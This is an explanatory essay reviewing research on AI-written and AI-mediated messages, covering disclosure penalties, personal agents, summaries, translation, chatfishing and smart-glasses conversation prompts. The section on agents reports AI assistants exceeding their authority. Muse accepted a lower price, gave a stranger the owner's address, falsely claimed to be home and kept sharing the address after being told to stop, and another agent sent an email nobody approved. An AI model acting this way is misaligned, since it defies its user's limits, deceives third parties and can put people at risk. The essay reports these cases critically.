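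If readers penalize AI use because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. A University of Arizona article about the research leaves open whether this will happen. The parts of the penalty probably won't all fade at the same rate, since condolence notes could seem inauthentic even if everyone used AI to write them.

The penalty for using AI depends on what the message is for. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writer of a text. They then told participants what share of the text AI had written or edited, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had written all 18 texts, so the researchers could announce any share from 0 to 100%. The larger the announced share, the more the writer's reputation suffered. Writers of thank-you letters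 and other friendly messages lost more trust, likability and apparent concern for others than writers of descriptive texts such as encyclopedia entries.

Some readers objected to even a little AI in an apology, and one questioned whether a letter was sincere at all after learning that AI accounted for 10% of it. Another, who read a letter to a friend in hospital, would have preferred a few words in the writer's own voice. People who were more confident in using and recognizing AI were more tolerant. Participants rated each author before and after learning about the AI, so they could easily guess what the study was about, which may have exaggerated the changes in their ratings.

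People also seem to judge others' use of AI more harshly than their own. In research that PsyPost reported on managers' emails, participants tended to see AI as a helpful tool when they imagined using it themselves, but were more likely to doubt the sincerity of a supervisor who used it.

### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

Most senders don't say that they used AI, so the penalty might rarely apply. Zhu and Molnar tested this by including people who were told nothing about AI. Their 647 American participants imagined receiving an email from Alex, either a friend expressing thanks, a colleague giving feedback, or an applicant for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had written all four emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity, diligence and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a single scale with an average of zero.

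Participants who believed Alex had written every word of the email gave him a score of 0.39, while those who believed a chatbot had written all of it gave him −0.94, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Some of those who knew about the chatbot called Alex lazy and insincere. But participants who heard nothing about AI gave him 0.43, which was not statistically different from the score for a human writer. Those who were told that either Alex or a chatbot might have written the email gave him 0.13.

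Zhu and Molnar used this last result to estimate how strongly people suspected AI. If *p* is the probability that a reader assigns to AI, the reader's impression should be a weighted average of the other two:

*impression when unsure = p × impression if AI + (1 − p) × impression if human*

With the scores above, *p* is about 19%. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the 46% is a share of people, many of whom had used AI for only a few messages, so 19% might be a reasonable guess about any single email. This defence does not work for the participants who heard nothing about AI, because the same formula gives them a *p* of about zero.

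Participants apparently knew that many people write with AI, but did not think of it while reading Alex's email. When asked afterwards, they guessed on average that 42% of Americans had used a chatbot for messages to others, and that 34% of the people close to them had.

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later with 654 other Americans, as Dolan (2026) reported in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*. The new scenarios included a social media post about an internship, text messages apologizing for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. The results were the same, with a penalty for known AI use and no sign of suspicion when nobody mentioned AI.

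This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty. These two ratings resemble the doubts about commitment and authenticity in Schilke and Reimann's account, and they fit the idea that readers value a message partly for the work behind it. But Zhu and Molnar did not vary effort independently of AI use, so participants may simply have disliked the AI user and rated everything about him lower. No group rated Alex without a message, so the experiments also cannot show whether AI use counts against him or only removes a reason to think well of him, though words such as "lazy" suggest the former.

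Molnar reported in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day judged known AI use slightly less harshly than others did. When nobody mentioned AI, these frequent users were just as trusting as people who never used it, although the researchers had expected them to be harder to fool. Using AI themselves apparently did not make them suspect that others had used it.

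Molnar came to the question through university teaching, where suspicion of AI is now routine, and he suspects that academics are not typical in this. He and Zhu have begun to test whether people become more watchful when the stakes are high, as in grading or hiring, or only after a bad personal experience. In their experiments, nothing depended on being right about Alex, and participants read a single message from someone they had to imagine.

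### Better impressions, no difference, and labels that change little

Zhu and Molnar kept the text the same and changed what readers believed about it. In practice, AI also changes the text, usually in the sender's favour. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, the readers who trusted AI-assisted writers with more money had been told nothing about AI. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions on political questions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

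Both advantages depended on how much the AI had distorted readers' impressions of the writer. When the distortion was small, readers gave the writer only 0.58 pence more and were no more persuaded than by the human text. When it was large, the gains were 2.49 pence and 2.87 points. Someone who uses AI without saying so can therefore benefit twice, because readers assume the sender wrote the message and it is often more impressive than what the sender would have written alone.

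Joos and colleagues found no such benefit in their LinkedIn experiment. Participants, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated AI-altered posts only 0.016 points more trustworthy than human ones on a five-point scale, a difference well within the range of chance. The two studies' results may differ because of the original writing. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed weak writing most, and people who post on LinkedIn have often polished their text already. But Joos and colleagues used only six posts, and which post a participant read affected the ratings far more than whether AI had altered it.

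The prompt also affected trust. Posts seemed more trustworthy when the model had added an idea than when it had only refined the text, even though the supposed author had never had that idea or checked it. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the altered ones lower, a weak form of the Replicant Effect. But hardly any participants could reliably detect the alterations, and on average the effect disappeared.

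Labeling a message as AI-generated does not always make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, described an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which 1,601 Americans each read a short argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The argument had a label attributing it to an expert AI model or a human expert, or it had no label. The arguments moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this shift, even though 92% of participants believed the labels.

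This result is compatible with the disclosure penalty, because readers can assess an argument for paying athletes without caring who wrote it, while an apology matters for what it reveals about the person apologizing. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust, and the researchers collected the data in 2024. Still, the result suggests that a notice may not protect people from persuasive AI text, even though notices make readers think less of a friend who uses AI.

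### "Are you an AI?"

People sometimes become suspicious without a researcher prompting them. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with the Vandrevala Foundation's crisis helpline in India. Trained human counsellors conducted every conversation, and the foundation did not allow them to use AI. A language model searched the transcripts for clients who suspected they were talking to an AI, and found 1,157. The share of conversations with such suspicions rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

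These figures include only people who voiced their suspicion, so others may have suspected a machine without saying so. Some may also have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages, although these were marked as automated. People tended to become suspicious early in a conversation, often after the counsellor had left a question unanswered, repeated something or replied impersonally. In some cases the trigger was a slow reply, even though a machine could answer in seconds. Counsellors who were handling several chats at once, or following a safety script, could easily do all of these things.

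Of the clients who raised the question, 250 made clear they wanted a human, and two would have preferred AI. Most counsellors reassured them. About 55% of the reassured clients became less suspicious, and another 28% moved on to other things. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, 52% of clients kept asking, became frustrated or left. The counsellors were not randomly assigned to reassure or deflect, so those who deflected may have had more difficult conversations to begin with.

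The helpline findings qualify Zhu and Molnar's results. Almost all clients still took the counsellor for a person, or at least did not object, but suspicion became three times as common in nine months. It arose in live conversations where people badly wanted someone to listen, and in these cases the counsellors had done nothing to deserve it.

### How much a careful note is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what readers risk if they never suspect AI. Suppose half of all senders are sincere, and 80% of sincere senders and 20% of insincere ones write a careful note. Chatbots then make careful notes easier to write, and the share of insincere senders who send one rises to 70%. The table applies these percentages to 100 senders.

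| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful notes from sincere senders | 40 | 40 |
| Careful notes from insincere senders | 10 | 35 |
| Chance that a careful note is sincere | 80% | 53% |
| Careless notes from sincere senders | 10 | 10 |
| Careless notes from insincere senders | 40 | 15 |
| Chance that a careless note is sincere | 20% | 40% |

The chance that a careful note is sincere is the number of careful notes from sincere senders divided by the number of all careful notes. With AI, that is

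*40 / (40 + 35) ≈ 53%*

A careful note used to be good evidence of sincerity. Now it is hardly better than no evidence, since half of all senders are sincere anyway. Even if AI also led 95% of sincere people to write carefully, the chance that a careful note's sender was sincere would rise only to 58%.

Readers who have not adjusted still believe that 80% of careful notes are sincere, so they expect 60 of the 75 to be sincere when only 40 are. They also still give a careless note a 20% chance of being sincere, although the chance has risen to 40% because many insincere senders have switched to chatbots. As a result, they trust someone who writes her own clumsy but heartfelt apology less than someone who has a chatbot write one.

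Now suppose that 10 of the 40 sincere people who sent careful notes had used AI for the wording, along with 25 of the 35 insincere ones. If all 35 AI users admitted it, a reader who knew these numbers would put the chance that any one of them was sincere at 10 in 35, or 29%. Disclosure would therefore lower a sincere sender's chance of being believed from 80% to 29% with an unsuspecting reader, and from 53% to 29% with a reader who had already adjusted, so she would do better to keep quiet with either.

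If only sincere people disclosed using AI, disclosure would prove sincerity, and a sensible reader would think more of anyone who disclosed. Participants in the experiments did not reason this way, perhaps because they noticed the AI use more than the honesty. Schilke told Ober that people who admit something unflattering can lose more trust than they gain by being open. This gives insincere users of AI a strong reason to stay silent and sincere users little reason to disclose.

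Some employers are adjusting by relying less on written applications and more on personal recommendations, according to an article by Molnar that Katie Couric Media republished. This protects them from polished but empty letters, but it disadvantages good applicants who know nobody willing to recommend them.

### Is there a duty to disclose?

If senders lose this much by admitting they used AI, it matters whether they have a duty to disclose it. In *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, the philosophers Sahebi and Montefiore (2026) argue that people ought to disclose AI use unless it is trivial. They give the example of a woman's funeral where her best friend delivers a eulogy written by AI. The mourners may be right that the friend loved her, but they also believe, falsely, that the speech came from the friend's own thoughts and feelings, and they care whether it did.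 By not telling them, the friend withholds something they need to understand what they heard.

One objection is that people have always had help with words, from friends, speechwriters and spelling checkers, and seldom mention it. Sahebi and Montefiore accept part of this. They think that a worker who lets AI tidy up meeting notes deceives colleagues slightly, but does nothing impermissible. Whether such help is trivial depends on the setting, since even a spelling checker would matter in a spelling contest. In the funeral case, they allow that the friend's silence could be permissible, though still regrettable, if she was too overcome by grief to write anything and endorsed the AI's text as her own. Other reasons can therefore outweigh the duty they defend.

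The sincerity calculation suggests a different argument for disclosure. Each undisclosed AI message makes careful messages slightly less informative for everyone. One sender who discloses cannot reverse this, and she alone bears the penalty for disclosing. Organizations can spread this penalty by requiring everyone to disclose, an option that the University of Arizona article discusses alongside leaving the choice to individuals. Friends and families have no authority to impose such a rule, but a couple could agree not to send each other apologies written by a chatbot.

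Opponents can also object that disclosure creates false beliefs. A reader who learns that a message involved AI may assume the sender typed one line and let the AI do the rest, when she wrote the message herself and asked for help with her English. She could correct this by explaining exactly what the AI did, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Zhu and Molnar describe an earlier experiment on apologies in which the damage was smaller when AI had only translated the message or corrected its grammar. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when the AI had only proofread. These findings are compatible if a precise explanation reduces the damage without removing it.

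If nobody can check whether senders disclose their use of AI, a duty to disclose mainly burdens those who are honest enough to follow it. Exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, but that risk may not be enough to change a selfish person's mind. If disclosure reduces trust by 10 units and exposure reduces it by 15, to use invented numbers again, silence is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. The chance is usually far lower with readers who hardly ever suspect AI and cannot identify it when they try. It is higher between people who live together, or when dozens of students send their professors the same apology. The case for disclosure therefore has to rest mainly on what senders owe their readers, rather than on self-interest.

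A last objection to putting a notice on every message is that people largely ignore standard notices, as Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman point out. They suggest instead that AI systems could have an "accent", a way of writing that nobody would mistake for a person's. This could suit a customer service chatbot, but few people would want a recognizably mechanical condolence note sent in their name. A sender who writes "I had help with the wording" avoids the problem of ignored notices, because readers have not learned to skip personal remarks like this.

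A narrower duty to answer truthfully when asked is much easier to defend. It leaves people free to correct their grammar without mentioning it, and it applies when the other person has shown that they care about the answer. The helpline's clients asked because they wanted to know whether a person was listening, and the counsellors' reassurance seems to have helped most of them. That reassurance was honest because the counsellors were writing their own replies. It would have been misleading at best if they had been sending a chatbot's drafts.

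## When AI answers, summarizes or translates for someone

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the sender could read a message before it went out, and a person read it when it arrived. A personal agent is an AI system that reads, sends or answers messages for a user without the user approving each one, so the sender may never see what goes out in her name. If the receiver relies on an automatic summary, he may not read the message either, and the two can then reach an agreement in words that neither has seen.

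### One invitation, two assistants

Suppose Maya wants to see Daniel, a former colleague who has had a hard month. Both use an AI agent and mostly read summaries of their mail.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya's agent writes | "Ask Daniel to dinner on Saturday. No pressure, he's had a rough time." | A cheerful email that proposes seven o'clock and says there is no pressure | The agent picks the time and leaves out her concern for him |
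| Daniel's mail app summarizes | The email | "Dinner invitation, Saturday 7 pm. Reply needed." | "No pressure" becomes a request for an answer |
| Daniel's agent replies | "Probably, if I can get a babysitter." | "Daniel would love to come!" | The condition disappears |
| Maya's mail app summarizes | The reply | "Daniel confirmed for Saturday." | The mistake now looks like a settled fact |

Maya buys food for a guest who thinks he said maybe. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a 95% chance of preserving what mattered. All four would then preserve it only 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The steps aren't really independent, as this calculation assumes, but a later step can only guess at what an earlier one removed. The full emails are still in both mailboxes, but people use summaries to avoid opening them.

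People often discover a misunderstanding because the other person's answer is slightly odd. If Maya wrote "Great, see you at seven!", Daniel would probably mention the babysitter again, but his agent might just send back another friendly line.

Tone also depends on how well an agent can imitate the person it writes for. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had a language model rate the communication style of 20 people at one organization from records of their work conversations. The model then used its ratings to write replies to ten workplace scenarios for each person. Participants compared these with replies based on their self-ratings and replies that used no personal information, without knowing which was which. Overall, they preferred the replies based on the model's ratings, although this varied a good deal between people and scenarios.

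The model consistently rated people too high on socially desirable traits, so an agent that used such a profile might make a blunt person sound more considerate than they are. Participants judged only how well the replies represented them, and their colleagues might have judged differently.

### What Dots and Muse may do unasked

Early AI agents were supposed to check with the user before doing anything important. Futurism reported that the safety rules for Operator, a web-browsing agent OpenAI released in 2025, required the user's approval before it sent an email. Newer agents let users give permission in advance.

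OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, run on their own cloud computers and keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can send emails, browse the web and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. Meta's Muse, released a few weeks before Dots, does similar work and is free where it is available.

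Dots may look for ways to help without being asked, but they do this background research with read-only tools, which cannot send messages or change anything in connected apps. Any action that follows has to pass a separate check, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detected that its user had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it and sent it once he approved. Users can also write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Purchases always need approval, and users must change passwords themselves.

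Muse users choose whether the agent may only read their email or also send it, Fast Company Middle East reported. Muse asks before taking sensitive actions but carries out lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. Meta's executives said they were wary of asking too often, because people asked to approve every small step start approving without looking, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but asking less often means the software has to decide which actions are sensitive. That is hard with messages, because a reply like "Yes, that's fine" could confirm a lunch or accept a lower price.

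AI agents have sent messages that their users say they never approved. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said an agent called Instinct sent an innocuous email on her behalf, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

A dot also affects other people when it reads messages without sending any. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggests using a dot to spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange shifts. The volunteers told the organizer when they were free, and perhaps why. By the standard of contextual integrity, it matters whether they would expect a company's software to read those explanations too.

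### The buyer downstairs

Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how Muse, an AI assistant, answered a buyer's messages from the Facebook Marketplace account of Matt Robb, a technology reviewer. Muse accepted the Toronto man's offer for a used keyboard and sent him an address. He drove to the apartment building with his wife and daughter, and when he messaged from outside, Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and did not know that anyone was coming.

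Robb had allowed Muse to manage conversations with buyers and had given it his address as the pickup location. He says he had not authorized it to accept a lower price or to decide when a stranger should get the address. He then told Muse to stop sharing the address. When he tested the instruction with friends, Muse shared it again. This is mainly Robb's own account, though TechSpot also reported that Muse had given out a user's address without permission.

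The buyer had no way to know that he was dealing with software. The messages were in the first person, came from Robb's account and did not mention AI. By contrast, Meta (2025) says that when a business uses Meta's AI to reply, a label marks the response as "generated by AI". A private buyer has at least as much reason to want that label, since he may be about to visit a stranger's home.

Large companies can insist on knowing whether they are dealing with an AI agent. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly. An individual who gets a message from a friend's account has almost no way to make an AI identify itself.

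One planned feature would make agents easier to notice. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one into a thread and have it find a time that suits everyone, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Everyone on the thread could then see the agent's address among the recipients, as they would a human assistant's. If Maya had copied in her dot, Daniel would have known who had proposed seven o'clock. The feature would not help people notice when an agent sends messages from the user's own account.

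### Summaries the sender never sees

A sender chooses words for a particular reader but usually cannot tell whether that reader saw them or a summary. When Apple introduced AI summaries of phone notifications in 2024, one user's mother texted that a hike had almost killed her, and Apple's AI summarized this as a suicide attempt. That December, the BBC complained about a summary under its name that falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended summaries for news apps the following month.

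Those summaries came from a small model running on the phone, and current models are much less likely to misread a common exaggeration. But even an accurate summary can leave out what mattered. "Sam apologizes for missing your birthday" could summarize a single line or a page that took Sam an evening to write. Someone who reads only the summary misses the detail and effort that might have shown that Sam meant it. They also couldn't tell if Sam's chatbot had written the page.

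Summaries also appear beside public discussions. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 270 American Reddit users saw a post with an AI assistant next to it. For some, the assistant only summarized the post. For others, it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half the participants could see a short explanation of why the assistant produced its output.

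The explanation did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. Showing three functions made it seem more versatile, but had no other statistically significant effect after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Participants who thought the assistant was intelligent also tended to think it was principled and concerned for their interests. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a reader impressed by a fluent summary may also assume it is fair. Mao and colleagues measured opinions of the assistant, not whether people understood the post or noticed mistakes. They cite earlier research in which AI summaries in simulated social media discussions influenced readers' opinions.

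A slanted summary could therefore influence a discussion much as a slanted writing assistant does, and the people whose comments it summarizes may never find out. If it reduces someone's careful objection to "some users disagree," that person will see only that nobody replied.

### Talking through a translator

Live translation changes every message, but both people usually know it is there. A typical system turns speech into text, translates the text and speaks the result or displays it as captions, sometimes in smart glasses. An error at one stage carries over into the next.

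Two people may still misunderstand each other when a tool translates each sentence accurately. In *Effects of Machine Translation on Collaborative Work*, Naomi Yamashita and Toru Ishida (2006) studied eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan who had to identify figures by describing them to each other. Each pair did this once in English, a second language for everyone, and once in their own languages through machine-translated chat.

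People who repeatedly refer to the same figures in a shared language soon settle on short names, so "the one that looks like a person kneeling" becomes "the kneeler". Machine translation disrupted this in two ways. When a participant repeated the partner's term, the partner could see a different word, because translating from Japanese to Chinese does not exactly reverse translating from Chinese to Japanese. The system also translated the same term differently from one message to the next, so a shortened name might no longer refer to the same figure.

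The study is small and twenty years old, and modern translation is far better. A system that takes the whole conversation into account should keep its terms more consistent. But the experiment revealed a problem that tests on isolated sentences would miss, and it is worth repeating with current systems.

Translation systems also sometimes have to choose a level of formality that the original doesn't specify. English has one word for "you", while French has *tu* for friends and *vous* for strangers and superiors. A system that translates an English speaker's first message to her boyfriend's mother has to pick one. If it picks *tu*, the mother may find her too familiar, and the speaker won't know why the reply is cool.

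### Who gets the blame

If the mother knows that a machine is translating, she may blame it for the *tu*. *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, 2020) studied this kind of shift in blame by comparing successful and unsuccessful conversations in an ordinary messaging app and in one that offered smart replies. When a conversation failed in the app with smart replies, participants held the AI partly responsible and blamed their partner less than participants in the ordinary app did. When a conversation went well, participants gave the AI hardly any credit. The smart replies also increased trust between partners.

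The title borrows a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish used the phrase for human operators who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. In Hohenstein and Jung's experiment, the AI absorbed blame instead and protected a person.

This may not apply to agents that act alone. Participants in the experiment knew about the AI, so they could blame it. The man outside Robb's building didn't know an AI was involved, and as far as he could tell, the seller had lied to him. People who don't know about an agent are likely to put all the blame on its user.

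Once people learn that an agent was involved, they could blame the user either less or more. The agent did more than suggest a phrase, which should increase its share of the blame. But the user chose to hand over the conversation and decided what the agent could do, and the studies of disclosure suggest that people resent this choice in itself. An experiment could separate these effects by giving every participant the same broken promise and varying whether the other person typed the promise, approved it or never saw it.

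Agents might also make their users less honest. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16% were when they could have a machine do it and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. They never had to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, a seller who tells an agent to "get the best price you can" leaves it free to mislead the buyer without asking it to.

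The other person can also rarely check the excuse "My agent sent that." If people generally accept it, anyone who regrets a promise can use it, and others have less reason to trust promises from accounts with agents. It seems fairer to hold users to what their agents agree to, at least when the other side had no reason to suspect an agent. That would occasionally be hard on someone like Robb, but he, unlike the buyer, could limit what Muse was allowed to do.

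### Chatfishing

Journalists use "chatfishing" to mean letting AI conduct an online conversation, usually on a dating app, in a way that misrepresents who is talking or how involved they are. The word comes from "catfishing", which means courting someone under a false identity. A chatfisher's name and photographs may be real, but the conversation misleads the other person.

Nobody knows how common it is for people to let a chatbot write their replies to a date. In a 2025 survey by Match Group, which owns several dating apps, and researchers affiliated with the Kinsey Institute, 26% of single Americans said they had used AI to enhance their dating lives. That figure includes both people who asked for help with a profile and any who gave a chatbot screenshots of a chat and pasted in its replies for weeks.

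Help with wording and chatfishing can produce the same text, but they differ in whether the person is still taking part in the conversation. A man who knows what he wants to tell a woman, asks a chatbot to make it less stiff and reads her answer himself is still taking part. If software reads her answer and writes the next message, she may believe she is confiding in him about her father's illness when he has not read her message. Self-disclosure brings people closer partly because each knows that the other has heard. In chatfishing, he may never read what she discloses, and the disclosures she gets in return may come from a model.

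*The Cyrano effect*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted dating messages, found that users thought of AI as a way to express their true selves, while recipients who discovered it felt deceived. A shy person, or someone dating in a second language, may come across more accurately with help. But recipients use the messages to find out whether the sender is funny, patient or curious about them, and a chatbot can make anyone seem that way.

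One can reasonably defend an AI-written opening line by arguing that people have always exaggerated while courting, and that the messages only serve to arrange a first date, where both can judge for themselves. This defence gets weaker with every week of conversation, because by the time they meet she may have told him a great deal and turned down other people. He would also have to read the chat history before the date to know what she thinks they have already talked about.

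Approving each AI-written message is not enough to make the practice honest, since someone can approve a hundred charming replies without thinking about any of them. Telling the other person would remove the deception, and some couples might not mind. But two people whose AI agents wrote their messages would not be getting to know each other, even if both knew about it.

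## What smart glasses do to a face-to-face conversation

A man who used a chatbot to write his dating messages could also have smart glasses tell him what to say on the date. Researchers have built several assistants that prompt a wearer during a live conversation, either with text on a display or with a voice in the ear. Current hardware can support both forms. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 recent models, six of which have no display and can only help through sound.

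### From speech to prompt

The glasses on that list have three to six microphones each. Software transcribes the speech they pick up, works out who said what and passes the transcript to a language model, which writes a prompt for the wearer to read or hear. The chips in glasses are too weak for the largest language models, so the glasses usually send the harder work to a company's servers, which adds delay.

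A system that confuses the wearer with their conversation partner might suggest an answer to the wearer's own question. *SocialMind* (2024), an assistant that shows suggestions on augmented-reality glasses, recognizes the wearer's voice by the vibration it causes in the frame. This worked better than going by volume, which failed when the partner spoke as loudly as the wearer.

*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for most of the path. Its assistant whispers one to three words through a bone-conduction headset. It ran on an Apple computer with far more processing power than a pair of glasses.

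| Stage | What happens | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listening | The system collects sound in blocks | 0.96 s per block |
| Transcription | It turns each block into text | 0.02 s |
| Separating speakers | It marks who is talking | 0.006 s |
| Deciding | A small language model judges, when there is a silence, whether the wearer needs help | Silence counted in steps of 0.5 s |
| Writing | A larger model produces about two words | About 0.2 s, estimated from its speed |
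| Speaking | The system turns the words into sound and plays them | 0.04 s, then about 0.7 s to play |

The computing takes roughly 0.3 seconds in total. Most of the delay comes from waiting for enough sound to transcribe, waiting for a silence and playing the prompt, so a faster chip would not help much.

*SocialMind* uses a larger model and takes 2.8 seconds on average to produce a suggestion. To save time, it starts predicting what the partner means before the partner finishes the sentence, and it reuses stored suggestions when someone makes a similar remark. Reusing a suggestion takes 0.05 seconds, and with 200 stored, the system could do this about 36% of the time.

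### Why the prompt tends to come late

In ordinary conversation, the gap between one person's turn and the next is about a fifth of a second. Yet finding a single word and getting ready to say it takes at least 0.6 seconds, and preparing a whole sentence takes well over a second, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. People manage such short gaps only by planning their reply while the other person is still talking.

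If smart glasses give a prompt after the other person stops talking, it arrives when the wearer would normally have begun to answer. The wearer can wait for it, which leaves a silence, or start talking and try to take in the prompt while speaking. An earlier prompt would compete for attention while the wearer is already both listening and planning a reply.

Chen and colleagues tested the whispering assistant with 15 people. Each had three to five minutes to memorize a text on a subject such as quantum mechanics or the life of an invented person, and then answered questions about it in a casual conversation. They got 37% right without help and 86.7% with the assistant, but took longer to start answering, 4.89 seconds instead of 3.29. The extra 1.6 seconds is about what one would expect from the timings in the table. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain a little of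 the improvement, but hardly most of it.

Text on a display has a different problem, which is that people have to read it. ChatMuse, a 2026 assistant for small groups, limits its suggestions to 50 words. At the reading speed its designers assume, 238 words a minute, a suggestion of that length takes

*50 / 238 × 60 ≈ 12.6 seconds*

Nobody can read for that long in the middle of a conversation, so wearers have to skim.

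Whether a pause does harm depends on who is talking. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Each person then watched the recording and rated how connected they had felt at each moment. Strangers felt less connected around gaps of more than two seconds. Friends had more of these gaps and felt more connected as they entered them. Three raters who didn't know which pairs were friends also found the strangers' silences more awkward, especially as they got longer.

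This is a problem for *SocialMind*, whose 2.8-second delay would count as a long gap. Its designers tested it on sudden encounters with a superior or an unfamiliar colleague, where people most want help and a silence probably does the most harm. Over 90% of the 20 wearers called the delay acceptable, but the questionnaire did not cover their conversation partners' views. Friends may be affected too. Templeton and colleagues found that friends often laughed during long gaps, but a friend has less reason to laugh while waiting for the wearer to finish reading.

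### Where to put the text

A wearer who looks at a line of text misses some of the partner's expression and appears to lose interest. Designers have tried to avoid this by putting information where the wearer can see it without looking away from the partner's face.

The eye sees sharply only in a small area at the centre of its view. Outside that area, a person can notice a shape or a change of colour but can't easily read words. *Paracentral and near-peripheral visualizations* (Janaka, Haigh and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested a ring-shaped progress bar that the wearer saw around the other person's face. It compared the ring with a straight bar and with text, first with a partner on a screen and then with one in person. Each experiment had 12 wearers, according to a survey of the field, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Wearers preferred the ring,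 which distracted them less and let them keep eye contact.

*ParaGlassMenu* (2023) extended the idea from showing information to giving commands. Its circular menu also surrounded the partner's face, and the wearer used a small controller worn on a finger to do things such as adjust a lamp. In a test where 20 people took part in simulated conversations, the menu helped them balance the task and the conversation better than a phone, a voice assistant or a straight menu in the glasses. A second experiment, with 12 pairs in real conversations, supported the result and found the menu socially acceptable.

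A ring can show download progress but can't suggest an answer to a question. When glasses display text, designers have mostly tried to keep it close to the conversation partner's face. *ChatAR* (2025) displayed background information about words that came up in conversation. Text that followed the partner's face suited the wearer's eye movements better than text in a fixed position. Conversations became livelier with the system, although badly timed information sometimes interfered with them.

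In a group of three or more, the position of the text can mislead others about whom the wearer is paying attention to. In an early test for ChatMuse, one wearer complained that an answer had stayed fixed near another man in the group, so he had to look at that man to read it. To the others, he must have seemed interested in the man. The designers then made the text appear above the head of whoever the wearer was looking at. Most wearers liked this, but the text lagged when they turned quickly from one person to another.

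These experiments used research devices that could place information around or above a face. Some commercial glasses are less flexible. The Meta Ray-Ban Display has a screen in front of one eye and off to the side, and *PeriphAR* (2026) points out that displays like this make the wearer shift gaze and refocus often. The rings and menus may therefore work less well on such glasses than they did in the experiments.

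Glasses can also direct attention back to people. *Talk to Me, Not the Slides* (2026) tested a wearable assistant that tracks where a speaker is looking and reminds them to look at neglected parts of the audience. Four speakers using it made eye contact for 62.5% longer on average, and their 24 listeners found the talks more engaging. In a conversation, though, when a device prompts someone to look up, their eye contact is a weaker sign of interest than their partner thinks.

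### Prompts in a group conversation

Group conversations are harder to join than conversations between two people, because several others may be waiting to speak in the same pause. *ChatMuse* (Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant could help. The assistant tracks what everyone says, the emotion in their voices and who is facing whom, then decides whether to show the wearer a suggestion, such as a line to say or a person to bring into the discussion.

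The 18 participants formed six groups, each with one wearer. Every group had three conversations of about 15 minutes, on AI and careers, a trip to the Caribbean, and virtual reality in healthcare. The wearer's headset showed no suggestions in one conversation and showed them in the other two. In one of those two, the assistant also learned from the wearer's reactions to earlier suggestions. Zhou and colleagues measured how unevenly group members shared the conversation by taking the standard deviation of their percentages of speaking time, where zero means that everyone spoke equally.

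The average score across the six groups was 17.5 points without suggestions and 17.7 with the simpler assistant, so that version made no difference. With the learning version, the average fell to 6.1, and the score was lower in every group. This large improvement is puzzling because most participants noticed no difference between the two versions. The study had only six wearers, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Wearers did not find the conversations significantly more or less demanding with suggestions than without.

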